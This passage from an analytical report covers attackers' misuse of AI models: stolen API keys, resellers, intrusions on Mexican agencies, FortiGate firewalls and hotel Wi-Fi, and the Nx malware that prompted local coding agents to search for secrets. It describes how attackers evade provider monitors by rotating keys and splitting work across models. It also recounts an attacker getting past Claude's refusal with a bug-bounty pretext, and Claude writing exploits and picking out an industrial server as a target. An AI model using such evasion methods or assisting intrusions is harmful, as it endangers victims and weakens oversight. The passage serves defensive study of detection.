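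The rise is probably partly real, since the requests did move towards work inside networks, but its size is unreliable. The study also cannot support the researchers' claim that more attackers are using AI. The researchers selected well-documented accounts, so the number of accounts in the sample depends on Anthropic's records as well as on the number of attackers.

### Attackers the study could not include

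Attackers who spread their work across many accounts may be missing from the study or look less dangerous than they are. The Russian-speaking developer in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case, who held one short conversation per account, would have left too little detail in any one account to assess. The study also uses "account" and "actor" interchangeably. If Anthropic did not realise that several accounts belonged to one group, each might have received a low score for its own part of the attack.

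In its commentary *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may choose another provider or run an open model themselves, so the firm thinks the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. Cardiet and colleagues expect more attackers to leave as providers get better at catching them. Their employer's product would become more valuable if attackers left, but the reasoning is sound.

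After the study, Anthropic widened its classifiers and probes to catch the techniques associated with high scores. It is also developing ways to detect behaviour that ATT&CK does not cover, such as long autonomous sequences, an agent's own decisions about where to go next, and attacks that use tools connected through MCP.

Focusing on the techniques that scored highest in the past is a sensible use of limited time, but it could reinforce its own results. The classifiers will catch more accounts that use those techniques, and their flags will help give those accounts high scores. A later study would then link the same techniques to the most dangerous attackers, even if a different kind of attacker had gone undetected.

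Checking a random sample of ordinary accounts would avoid this problem but would find almost no attackers. If ten accounts in a million were malicious, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. Anthropic could learn more from attackers first reported by a victim or another company, because its own classifiers had no part in finding them. If those accounts had low scores before the report arrived, the score would be missing something important.

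## Attackers who ran Claude on stolen customer keys

Anthropic's study of banned accounts treated each account as one attacker, but some attackers use other people's accounts. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes three cases in which attackers ran Claude on API keys stolen from paying customers. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with every request so the provider knows which account to bill. Anyone with a copy of the key can use the model without a password.

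### A month of attacks on stolen keys

In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with companies that supply their software. Anthropic tracks this person as GTG-50029 and says the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched for keys in public containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Developers sometimes leave keys in them by mistake. The scanner checked which keys worked, and a proxy (a program that relays traffic) then rotated between them. According to Anthropic, this mixed the attacker's requests with those of the keys' owners.

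The hacktivist's framework gave subagents separate jobs, such as scouting a target, reviewing its code and checking findings from other AI models. Claude also helped develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites. The exploit worked on at least four sites. The agents copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from a platform for managing political campaigns. The hacktivist also tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect the site.

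The stolen databases totaled between 12 and 26 gigabytes and included details of party donors and applications from students, some of them minors. The hacktivist combined stolen records with tens of millions of rows from earlier leaks to create dark-web services where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

Few honest customers would ask for such a service, so the traffic contained strong evidence of misuse. But Anthropic does not say how many keys the hacktivist used, what first drew its attention, or when it noticed. The campaign's month-long duration therefore doesn't show how much the stolen keys delayed detection.

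### Keys taken during break-ins

GTG-50014 covers several clusters of extortionists who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys left in the code. This search and a second one for GitHub access tokens supplied the credentials for most of the confirmed break-ins linked to that affiliate.

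During several intrusions, the affiliates also found AI keys and switched their own attack work to them. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued attacking a nonprofit they had already breached. The affiliate who had collected the apps also kept working on a shop for stolen payment cards that was disguised as a French police website. Three weeks is a long time for such attackers, who in another break-in went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

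GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It then targeted an AI vendor that ran automated evaluations in a sandbox. The actor planted malicious instructions in the sandbox to extract the credentials stored there, including the production keys that the vendor's live products used for several AI providers. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* advises customers to keep separate keys for testing, a practice that would have made this theft less damaging.

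The actor's system automatically switched from its own keys to the stolen ones. It kept attacking the vendor, which was presumably now being billed for those attacks, and attacked unrelated targets at the same time. In a later campaign, the actor attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days, using a method that had already worked and making small changes for each target. Anthropic does not say how many of these attacks succeeded. The actor's stated goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed.

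### Resale value, free computing and cover

According to Anthropic, someone with a stolen key can sell it, use computing at someone else's expense, and disguise who they are, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

The resale market has grown quickly. In 2024, researchers at the security company Sysdig documented the use of stolen credentials to run AI models and called it "LLMjacking". Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions aimed at exposed AI services between December 2025 and January 2026. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for these credentials. In Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, Jamie Collier, an adviser in Google's threat intelligence group, says that criminals pay much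 more for a company's AI account than for a private one. The article adds that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums more than doubled in 2026.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a criminal who used a stolen key to supply a reseller called Jet Night. The criminal made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night charged subscribers about $60 a month, so the stolen computing was worth more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions.

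An attacker can't easily get the full value of free usage, cover and resale income from the same stolen key. An owner who gets a million-dollar bill will soon notice and cancel the key. An attacker who wants cover has to use the key lightly enough that the owner doesn't notice, and avoid selling it to a reseller who will exhaust it. GTG-50029's rotation of keys fits this approach, since it spread the work across several owners' bills.

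### Why a trusted account misleads the provider

Providers use an account's identity and history as evidence. Throwaway accounts like those in OpenAI's ScopeCreep case can look suspicious, but a stolen key may belong to a known company with a working payment method and months of ordinary use.

The effect can be large even if a monitor scores the requests correctly, because misuse is much rarer among established accounts than among new ones. Suppose one in 10,000 new accounts is malicious, but only one in a million established business accounts is, and a certain flag is 1,000 times as common among attackers as among honest users. A flagged new account then has about a 9% chance of being malicious, while a flagged business account has a 0.1% chance. Investigators who start with the most likely cases would reach the new account much sooner, even if both accounts had sent identical requests.

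Rotation also makes the extra traffic hard to see. If an attacker splits 3,000 requests a day evenly across ten keys, and each owner normally sends 20,000, traffic on each account rises by only 1.5%. Most companies' usage varies from day to day, so a monitor that flags sudden increases would probably miss it.

A stolen key does much less to hide the attacker's requests. A coding agent usually resends its history with each request, so the latest request would contain much of the conversation even if the proxy changed keys on every turn. A classifier or probe that ignores the account's reputation could score that request as usual. A per-user buffer of suspicious requests might also work if the attacker used only one stolen key.

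If attackers rotated the stolen keys, each buffer would receive only part of the evidence, so the provider would need to compare accounts. Linking accounts by payment method wouldn't help, because the keys belong to unrelated customers.

The risk is greatest with customers allowed to do offensive security work, since a thief could gain that permission along with the key. This may be why Anthropic makes organisations disable API keys before it gives them the two higher tiers of cyber access.

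### Signals that remain

Anthropic does not explain how it discovered any of the three actors. It does publish technical indicators, and *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's reporting. Martin also notes that Anthropic's report gives no broader figures on the scale of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how often attackers use stolen keys.

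The table separates signals that appear in the report from those that are only inferences from the cases.

| Signal | Basis | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Network origin | Report: lists addresses that the attackers' traffic came from in all three cases | Attackers can rent new addresses, and honest staff travel |
| Shared infrastructure | Report: ties GTG-50020's attacks on thirty companies to its earlier attack | Unrelated customers may use the same hosting company |
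| Irregular account metadata | Report: describes its use against resellers and model copying, not these intrusions | Unusual accounts are often honest |
| Changed tasks | Inference: an accounting firm's key starts to scan networks | The firm may have hired a security tester |
| Changed tools | Inference: the tool list in a request now includes password crackers | A thief may use the same coding agent as the owner |
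| Changed hours | Inference: an office's key becomes busy at night | Many companies run automated jobs overnight |
| One project on unrelated accounts | Inference: the same notes or target list appears under several keys | Contractors may reuse their notes for different clients |

Even the signals from the report may not have led to the first detection, since investigators could have compiled the lists of addresses after identifying the attackers.

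The last signal looks the most promising for these cases. GTG-50020 switched from its own keys to its victim's, so the same work may have continued under a different account. A provider that had already noticed the first account could search other accounts for the same project. GTG-50029 had no account of its own in the campaign, but it rotated through stolen keys, so similar instructions may have appeared under several customers who had no reason to share them. An attacker could reword the instructions for each key, though that would take effort and might confuse the agents.

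Combining signals reduces false alarms less than it might seem, because a company that hires a contractor in another country could change its tasks, hours and network origin on the same day.

A provider might also catch a thief who is testing keys. Help Net Security reports that one group tested keys from public GitHub repositories with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. The provider could still see one address trying keys that belonged to many unrelated customers. This is also an inference, and the method would fail if the thief used a different address for each test.

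### Resellers between the user and the provider

Most people who want discounted access to AI models buy it from a reseller rather than steal keys themselves, and they may not know where the reseller's access comes from. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude. Anthropic says the group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, used its software to steal the customers' Anthropic login details, and then sold those details to other resellers.

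GTG-50021 therefore helped supply the trade in real Claude access. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* describes how that trade works. A customer's request goes to the reseller's server, which forwards it to the model with a stolen key and returns the answer. The provider sees the server's address and the victim's account, while the reseller keeps the customer's name, address and payment details. If the provider cancels the key, the reseller can switch the customer to another key.

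Many people may also use the same stolen key. A student's essay and part of an intrusion could arrive under one account within seconds, so the account's history would not reflect any one person's activity. Monitoring could still show that requests from a small company's account had become unusually varied, but not which requests came from the same person.

Some customers have ordinary reasons for using resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access through their own credentials without documenting where requests go. The researchers found these services used in 187 academic papers, many by authors in places where providers restrict access. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. The researchers don't claim that the services used stolen keys.

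They also tested whether customers got the model they had paid for. Of 24 endpoints at three of the services, 11 failed a test that tries to identify a model from its answers. The test can't prove which model replied, but the failures suggest that others besides GTG-50021 substituted a different model.

A reseller's customers also put their own computers at risk. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites research by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious intermediaries that could alter an agent's tool calls or steal secrets. Since a coding agent runs the commands it receives, a dishonest reseller could choose what runs on a customer's computer.

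To counter model copying, Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. It can also demand proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country. This check should work well against accounts in false names. If the attacker is using a stolen key, however, the request might go to the real owner, who could pass the check and leave the thief's access in place. The request would then help only if it prompted the owner to look for misuse.

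### Cutting off a key, and telling its owner

When a provider finds an attacker using a customer's key, it can disable the key, but the customer's own software may depend on it. If a hospital's booking service used that key, disabling it would stop the bookings too. The provider could also be wrong, since the suspicious activity might be a security test the hospital ordered.

Waiting for the owner to reply can be worse, because at the pace of GTG-50020's campaign, a day's delay would let the attacker reach seven or eight more companies. The owner may also be losing money. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes Google's report of fraudulent charges above $100,000 in one day.

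Companies outside AI face the same choice when their customers' keys leak. Proof, an online notarisation company, tells customers to create a replacement key before cancelling the old one, so their systems keep running. Paddle, a payments company, notifies the account owner immediately and may revoke the key, depending on how severe the exposure is. Its most serious category covers keys that unauthorised people are already using.

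An AI provider can instead block the harmful requests and leave the key working. This keeps the customer's service running, but it stops only the requests that the filters detect, and an attacker who sees repeated refusals may switch to another key. If the customer has a separate key for each use, they can disable the stolen one without stopping everything else.

Disabling keys disrupts resellers. Help Net Security reports that Jet Night announced several outages, which Google thinks probably happened because victims had revoked their keys. Disabling keys would disrupt an attacker like GTG-50029 much less, because the proxy could continue with the remaining keys. As with GTG-1002's many accounts, the provider would have to choose between disabling each key as it turns up and finding them all first.

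Replacing keys on a schedule limits the damage even if nobody detects the theft. Anthropic suggests replacing them, for example, every 90 days. If a thief takes a key at a random point in that cycle, the next replacement has only a 23% chance of interrupting three weeks of misuse. Weekly replacement, which Anthropic requires for its lowest tier of verified cyber access, would end the misuse within seven days, unless the thief could also steal the new key.

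Anthropic has published a procedure for keys that leak through public GitHub repositories. GitHub (2024) announced that it would search for these keys and forward any it found to Anthropic, which says it automatically deactivates them and sends the owner a detailed email. Anthropic evidently considers the risk of misuse of a public key greater than the harm of interrupting the customer's service.

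That procedure would have missed many of the keys in these cases. GTG-50029 searched public containers, GTG-50014's affiliates found AI keys in systems they had broken into, and GTG-50020 took keys from a sandbox. Searching source code also misses keys that are added to a website only when developers build the finished version. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of exposed keys from 14 service providers, found that the vast majority of leaks on live websites arose this way.

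Anthropic has disclosed less about keys that attackers are already using. In the GTG-50014 case, it says it "engaged" victims to deal with the threat, and those victims probably included some of the keys' owners. Its accounts of GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 don't mention telling the owners, though it may have done so privately, since it says generally that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Anthropic advises customers who suspect a theft to delete the key immediately. But if an attacker adds only a little traffic, the owner may have no reason to suspect a theft unless the provider contacts them or their own usage records show it.

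## Intrusions that outsiders also saw, or saw first

For most of the cases so far, only the provider that caught the attacker has given a detailed account. In 2026, outside investigators described several AI-assisted intrusions using evidence from victims' networks and from servers that attackers had left open. One of the groups they described also appears in Anthropic's September 2026 report, so the two accounts can be compared.

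### One espionage group, two views

Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006. At least one of its operators speaks Russian. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic found more than 20 organisations that the group had attacked, scouted or planned to attack, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The targets included ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The figure seems to be a minimum because, according to the same account, the group scanned systems at more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations. The group copied mail from at least eight organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

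Espionage groups have traditionally used custom malware until security companies learned to recognise it, then had to write more. GTG-20006 gave the rewriting to AI agents. Some agents checked whether security products were flagging the group's malware, and if one was, agents changed and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected. People mainly adjusted the instructions for these workflows and chose the targets.

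Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders. It says attackers can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. It doesn't say how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded, so the case shows that the group automated the cycle but doesn't show that it outpaced defenders.

Microsoft (2026) reported on part of the same activity on July 31, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft described a group that took control of guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues and redirected guests' traffic through its own servers. Some guests then saw fake software updates that contained malware. From July 16, the group sent others to a genuine Microsoft sign-in page and tricked them into approving the attackers' login. Anthropic says it saw GTG-20006 use the method that Microsoft calls CaptiveCrunch. Microsoft also found malware posing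 as a "Cloud Sync Service", which matches a program called CloudSyncSvc that Anthropic lists.

The two companies learned different things:

| Question | Microsoft's view, from networks and devices | Anthropic's view, from the group's use of Claude |
|---|---|---|
| How did the group take over the Wi-Fi? | Still under investigation, though similar equipment at many venues suggested a shared service | With stolen administrator credentials, after breaking into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi |
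| How far did it spread? | Widespread, in several countries | No count of hotels or guests |
| What did the malware do? | Recorded keystrokes, sound and video, and stole passwords and files | Ran on Windows, Android and iOS, with agents rebuilding detected versions |
| How did the group use AI? | For a significant portion of the operations, with no model named | For nearly every stage, from choosing web domains to sorting stolen data |
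| Whom did it want to reach? | Corporate travellers, according to the security company ReliaQuest, which Microsoft cites | Especially people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers |

Microsoft could see that the group was changing its main malware rapidly, and Anthropic's record shows how. Similarly, in the last row, someone studying a hotel network sees business travellers losing their passwords, while the provider could see which travellers the attackers cared about. But Anthropic's account of the hotel operation, which describes malware ready for delivery, doesn't include the number of guests who installed it, because only someone with access to the devices could count them.

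The companies' accounts don't make clear who discovered the attacks first. Microsoft dates the group's AI-assisted operations to February 2026 and the hotel attacks to early May. ReliaQuest published first, on July 23, but did not name a culprit, according to CyberInsider. Anthropic doesn't say when the group first used Claude or when the bans took place, only that the period its report covers ended in August 2026.

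Microsoft thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help, which means both companies were involved before July 31. None of the three says who alerted whom or what OpenAI contributed, so the case can't be counted as either a success or a failure for Anthropic's monitors.

Some of the activity a provider sees never reaches a victim. Another group in Anthropic's report, the Chinese-speaking GTG-10007, had Claude search security products for unknown flaws and test exploits on copies of the products in its own lab. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The products' makers would have had nothing to detect until someone used an exploit against a customer.

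### The Mexican government agencies

Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found a campaign against Mexican government agencies through records the attacker had left exposed. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to observe hackers online when they came across the publicly available evidence, which included long conversations with Claude.

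Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that the campaign ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and breached nine agencies. The recovered files record 1,088 prompts, from which Claude Code ran 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. That is about one prompt for every five commands, so the operator supervised the agent much more closely than GTG-1002's operators had.

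Gambit says the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Some of the named victims dispute its account. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to Gambit, the attacker compromised several victims manually, so not every breach is evidence of what Claude can do.

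Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting industrial equipment, to examine the attack on a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* covers more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. Dragos found that Claude did most of the technical work. Claude also identified a server that connected the utility's office network to its industrial systems, though it had not been told to look for one, and classified it as a valuable target. It tried many passwords, but none worked. Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial systems. The review supports Gambit's account of this attack, but it is not fully independent because Gambit supplied the files.

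Claude had refused at first. The attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, in which organisations pay researchers for reporting flaws. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, saying that in a genuine bug bounty "you don't need to hide your actions". The attacker then changed approach and got Claude to cooperate. An Anthropic representative said that Claude kept refusing some requests after the campaign was under way.

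Such refusals can come too late. Cisco Talos describes a model that objected to helping with denial-of-service attacks, which overload a target with traffic, only after the attack tools were finished. But a refusal also gives the provider a lead. In this case, a user argued with Claude about hiding evidence on a government network, then kept working against the same target. A record of that argument would have been good reason for a monitor to examine the next session. Neither Anthropic nor Gambit has said whether any monitor examined it.

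Anthropic's representative said the company investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This suggests Gambit's report prompted the investigation, although Anthropic may already have flagged the accounts. The representative also said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of Anthropic's newest models, included probes that could disrupt misuse, but gave no evidence of how they would have worked against this attacker.

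The bans probably came after most of the theft. Dragos says Gambit recovered the files in late February. By Check Point's dates, the campaign had already ended. The exact day of the recovery is uncertain, since Live Science (2026) dates Gambit's first post to February 24, which would have left very little time to analyze the files.

OpenAI also banned accounts, and said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the other reports. Gambit says ChatGPT advised the attacker on moving through networks and on the chance of being detected, and Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed the stolen data. OpenAI may have meant only the requests its systems recognised as harmful, and a request to summarise a server's contents in Spanish could easily have looked like office work.

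### The FortiGate firewalls

Amazon's investigators found their case in a similar way. During routine work, they identified a server hosting malicious tools, according to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The attacker had also left AI-generated attack plans, victims' settings and source code there, unencrypted and open to the public.

These files described a Russian-speaking individual or small group that had broken into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and its settings can include passwords and a map of the network. The attacker did not need to exploit a flaw in the devices because the owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step.

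AWS judged the attacker's own skill to be low to medium. The attacker used AI to write the tools and plans, but struggled whenever a network differed from the plan, and usually moved on to an easier target. The attacker still obtained the full password databases of several organisations.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which AWS does not name. The attacker used one to write tools and plan attacks, and the other for help when stuck inside a network. The attacker once submitted the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. That message alone gave the service strong evidence of an intrusion, though a penetration tester might send a similar one.

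AWS doesn't say whether either service refused any requests, had noticed the attacker, or banned the accounts. It says it shared technical indicators with partners, but not whether the two AI companies were among them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026) dates the disclosure to February 20, two days after the last activity AWS recorded.

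Another exposed server revealed a much longer operation using Bissa Scanner, a system for breaking into websites in bulk. It had been running since September 2025 by the time researchers described it in April 2026. Check Point Research says it had more than 900 confirmed victims and collected passwords and AI companies' API keys. Its operator used Claude Code to understand and repair the scanner's code and to pick out the most valuable access. The researchers found no sign of a jailbreak. The operator may not have needed one, since much of this work resembles ordinary software maintenance.

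### How long each case ran

| Case | Earliest reported activity | Discovery | Ban by an AI provider | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 and CaptiveCrunch | February 2026; hotel attacks from early May | No date given | By August 2026 | ReliaQuest, July 23; Microsoft, July 31; Anthropic, September |
| Mexican agencies | Late December 2025 | Gambit, February 2026 | By February 25, by Anthropic and OpenAI | February 24; technical report on April 10 |
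| FortiGate firewalls | January 11, 2026 | Amazon, by February 20 | None reported | February 20 |
| Bissa Scanner | September 2025 | Outside researchers, by April 2026 | None reported | April 2026 |

The table doesn't show how quickly any provider noticed an attacker, because no provider has published when it first became suspicious in these four cases. For GTG-1002, Anthropic did say that it noticed the attacker less than two weeks after the first confirmed attack. The Mexican campaign lasted about seven weeks and Bissa Scanner at least six months. In each case, either no provider stopped the attacker for good during that time or the attacker got back in.

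### Work divided between several models

In the Mexican case, neither AI company could see the whole operation from its own traffic. Claude broke into systems and collected data, a program sent the data to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for analysis, and the attacker used the results to give Claude new tasks. Anthropic could see the commands without all of the analysis that had shaped them, while OpenAI could see the data but not necessarily how the attacker had obtained it.

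Splitting the evidence this way can make a monitor that relies on weak clues much less effective. In the earlier example, twenty mildly suspicious requests raised the chance that a user was an attacker to 91%. If the attacker sends ten of them to each of two providers, each provider sees a chance of only about 1%.

EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals can rent, uses different AI models for different tasks. According to Check Point Research, it uses Meta's open-weight Llama models, which anyone can download, to search stolen email and write fraudulent payment requests. It accesses these models through the hosting company Groq. It uses an OpenAI model only to translate stolen messages for its customers. Check Point Research believes the developers kept the riskiest work away from OpenAI because OpenAI monitors its models more closely. Price and quality may also explain the choice,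 since Check Point Research also says the small Llama model was cheap and the OpenAI model was better at languages.

Groq could still monitor what customers do with the models it hosts, but if attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no outside company receives the prompts. Check Point Research found criminals on underground forums recommending this for that reason. The more advanced attackers it studied used commercial models for most tasks and open models for tasks that commercial providers restrict. A provider might therefore see a user's harmful requests stop while the harmless ones continue, and wrongly conclude that its refusals had worked.

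Victims can see what an attacker did, but they can rarely tell which model helped. Microsoft suspected that AI had helped write one program, partly because of its detailed comments, and AWS noticed comments that only repeated function names. Such comments may be signs of AI use, but victims can't tell from them which provider could close the attacker's account.

AI-written tools may also make it harder to tell attackers apart. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns in Latin America in which AI agents carried out attacks. One, whose operators apparently spoke Spanish and used Claude, targeted governments. The other targeted Brazilian financial institutions. The two groups used some of the same hacking tools and developed similar ones, so Trend Micro at first thought they might be connected. It now tracks them separately because the second group seems to speak Portuguese, and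 says the similarities may be a coincidence. If two unconnected attackers ask the same model for the same kind of tool, they may well get similar code. A provider could compare the accounts directly, which a victim with only the code can't do.

### Why nobody knows the miss rate

Check Point Research says all the operations in its digest came to light through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI providers. The victims' own defences caught none of them, because commands from an AI agent look much like those of a skilled person. CaptiveCrunch, which became public two months later, is at least a partial exception, since Microsoft and ReliaQuest could study it from the networks and devices it affected. But a victim who detects an intrusion may never learn that AI was involved, in which case the intrusion won't appear in any count of attacks that AI providers missed.

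In principle, outsiders' discoveries could be used to estimate a provider's recall. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of the next catch carry a mark. Here the marked fish are the attackers that the provider caught by itself. If it caught *c* attackers, outsiders found *n* who used its models, and *m* appear on both lists, then

$$\text{estimated recall} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{estimated number of attackers} = \frac{c\,n}{m}$$

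Suppose a provider caught 40 attackers and outsiders found 10, four of whom the provider had already caught. The provider's estimated recall would be four out of 10, or 40%, so its 40 catches would imply about 100 attackers in all. The two lists together contain 46 attackers, so about 54 would have escaped both the provider and the outsiders.

Nobody outside the providers can do this calculation, because *m* is unknown. Anthropic hasn't said whether it had noticed the Mexican attacker before Gambit did, or what it knew about Bissa Scanner. The providers in the FortiGate case have not been named.

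Three cases are also too few to estimate a provider's recall. Even if all three had involved the same provider and it had missed every one, its monitor could still be fairly good, because a monitor with 63% recall would miss three attackers in a row about 5% of the time.

The method also assumes that outsiders and the provider find attackers independently. Outsiders discovered all three of these operations because an attacker had left a server open. Attackers that careless may also write careless prompts, which would make them easier for the provider to catch. The two lists would then overlap too much, and the estimate of the provider's recall would be too high. Attackers who protect their servers and disguise their requests would be missing from both lists.

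The estimate would also depend on what counts as catching someone. Claude repeatedly refused the Mexican attacker, and some of those refusals may have left a record in Anthropic's systems. Anthropic caught the attacker early if a refusal counts, but probably did not if the only thing that counts is a ban that prevents the theft.

Providers could supply part of the missing information by saying who found each case first. Anthropic already does this in the influence operations chapter of its September report, where it says, for example, that it discovered a Russian propaganda network in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. In the chapter on cyberattacks, Anthropic does not say how it found GTG-20006 or most of the other groups.

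## What a company can watch when its staff use outside AI tools

Outside investigators found several AI-assisted intrusions in 2026 before any provider is known to have stopped them, so a company can't leave detection to its AI provider. What the company can see depends on whether an outsider's agent attacks its network, an attacker takes control of an agent its staff use, or a thief uses its API key to run attacks elsewhere.

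The company's own contract with an AI provider is little help against an outsider's agent, because the attacker may have an account with another provider or run an open model that no provider monitors. The company has to rely on ordinary network defences, which still matter. The FortiGate attacker, for example, depended on exposed management pages and weak passwords.

A company can check more evidence when an attacker uses the company's own agent or key, because the evidence is on its machines or its bill. Many companies use AI through a wrapper service, a product built on someone else's model, such as a tool that reviews contracts. The wrapper service may also hold some of the evidence. It may send every customer's requests to the provider under one key, so the provider can't easily tell the customers apart.

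| Situation | What the model provider sees | What the company sees | What a reseller or wrapper service sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's agent attacks the company | The attacker's prompts, commands and results, but not whether the company agreed to a test | Scans, logins and file access on its own systems, but rarely which model helped | The attacker's requests and payment details, if the attacker buys access through it |
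| An attacker steers the company's own agent | The planted instructions and the agent's actions, under the company's account | The programs that ran, the files they opened and the connections they made, plus the conversation if it keeps a copy | The same conversation and the customer's name, if the agent runs through it |
| A thief uses the company's key elsewhere | The thief's requests and the network address they came from | Extra usage on its bill, but not the requests | Extra usage that matches no customer, if the stolen key is its own |

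Anthropic reports that several attackers planted instructions in wrapper services that used LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different models, and stole the services' production keys. A customer of such a service might have no record of the theft.

### The Nx compromise

On August 26, 2025, an attacker published altered versions of Nx, a software build tool installed about six million times a week. *S1ngularity*, which Strumpflohner wrote on behalf of the tool's maintainers, reports that the attacker had stolen the token the maintainers used to publish on npm, a public registry of software packages. When a developer installed an altered version, a script automatically searched the machine for passwords and keys, tried to use AI tools already installed there, and uploaded what it found to a public page on GitHub.

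Strumpflohner says the altered packages were available for four hours. Kurmi (2025) says they were available for just over five hours in *s1ngularity*, a report from the security company StepSecurity. Kurmi calls the attack the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools for reconnaissance and data theft.

The malware looked for Claude Code, Google's Gemini tool and Amazon Q. Any that worked ran under the victim's login, so the attacker needed no AI account. The malware prompted the AI tool to list files that might contain something valuable, and used ordinary code for the upload.

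Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* measured how well this worked. The security company collected leaked data from more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,700 users whose secrets became public. About half of the victims had at least one of the AI tools installed, and most of those had Claude. Many attempts then failed:

- Claude refused in almost a quarter of its interactions. The attacker changed the instructions during the attack, and refusals followed when one version claimed to be part of a penetration test.
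- Almost a quarter of Gemini interactions failed because the tool, by default, could not search outside the project's folder.
- Some tools lacked credit or a valid login, and many others searched only Nx's own folder, which held nothing sensitive.

The AI step led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 unique working secrets in about 20,000 of these files, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000. The malware's ordinary code stole most of the secrets, so a company that monitored only its AI tools would have missed most of the theft. But most of the secrets the AI tools found were for AI services and cloud platforms, which are the credentials that thieves sell.

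The attacker, or someone else who found the leaked GitHub tokens, then used them to make private code public. This exposed more than 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations.

### What the victims' employers could have logged

The most distinctive evidence was on the developers' machines, where security software can record which program started which. In this case, a package installation started an AI tool. Developers usually start these tools themselves, so a company could set an alert for that sequence without reading any prompts. The alert would also go off for teams that deliberately run agents from installation scripts, but the company could list those scripts as exceptions.

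The AI tool's own log would have been harder to interpret. A company that exported Claude Code's activity might have seen a session in which the agent searched many folders and nobody approved the individual steps. A developer who gives the agent a long job and leaves it unattended can produce the same pattern. Claude Code also records the account in use, and the malware was using the developer's, so investigators who relied on that record alone could have accused the developer, who was a victim.

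Network logs would probably have helped even less, since a developer's machine contacts GitHub and AI providers all day. A record of the package versions installed on each machine would have been more useful, because the company could have found its exposed machines with one search once Nx published its list of affected versions.

The first uploads often went to employees' own GitHub accounts, which their employers' logs did not cover. The later stage left more evidence. Wiz advises companies to search their GitHub audit logs for a single user copying many repositories in a short time. It also published details of the script the attacker used in this stage.

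### What the AI providers could have known

An AI provider received the malware's instructions and whatever the provider's agent found. A single request would not have been very suspicious, because coding agents list files constantly, and the provider could not see that malware had sent the request or what happened to the list afterwards.

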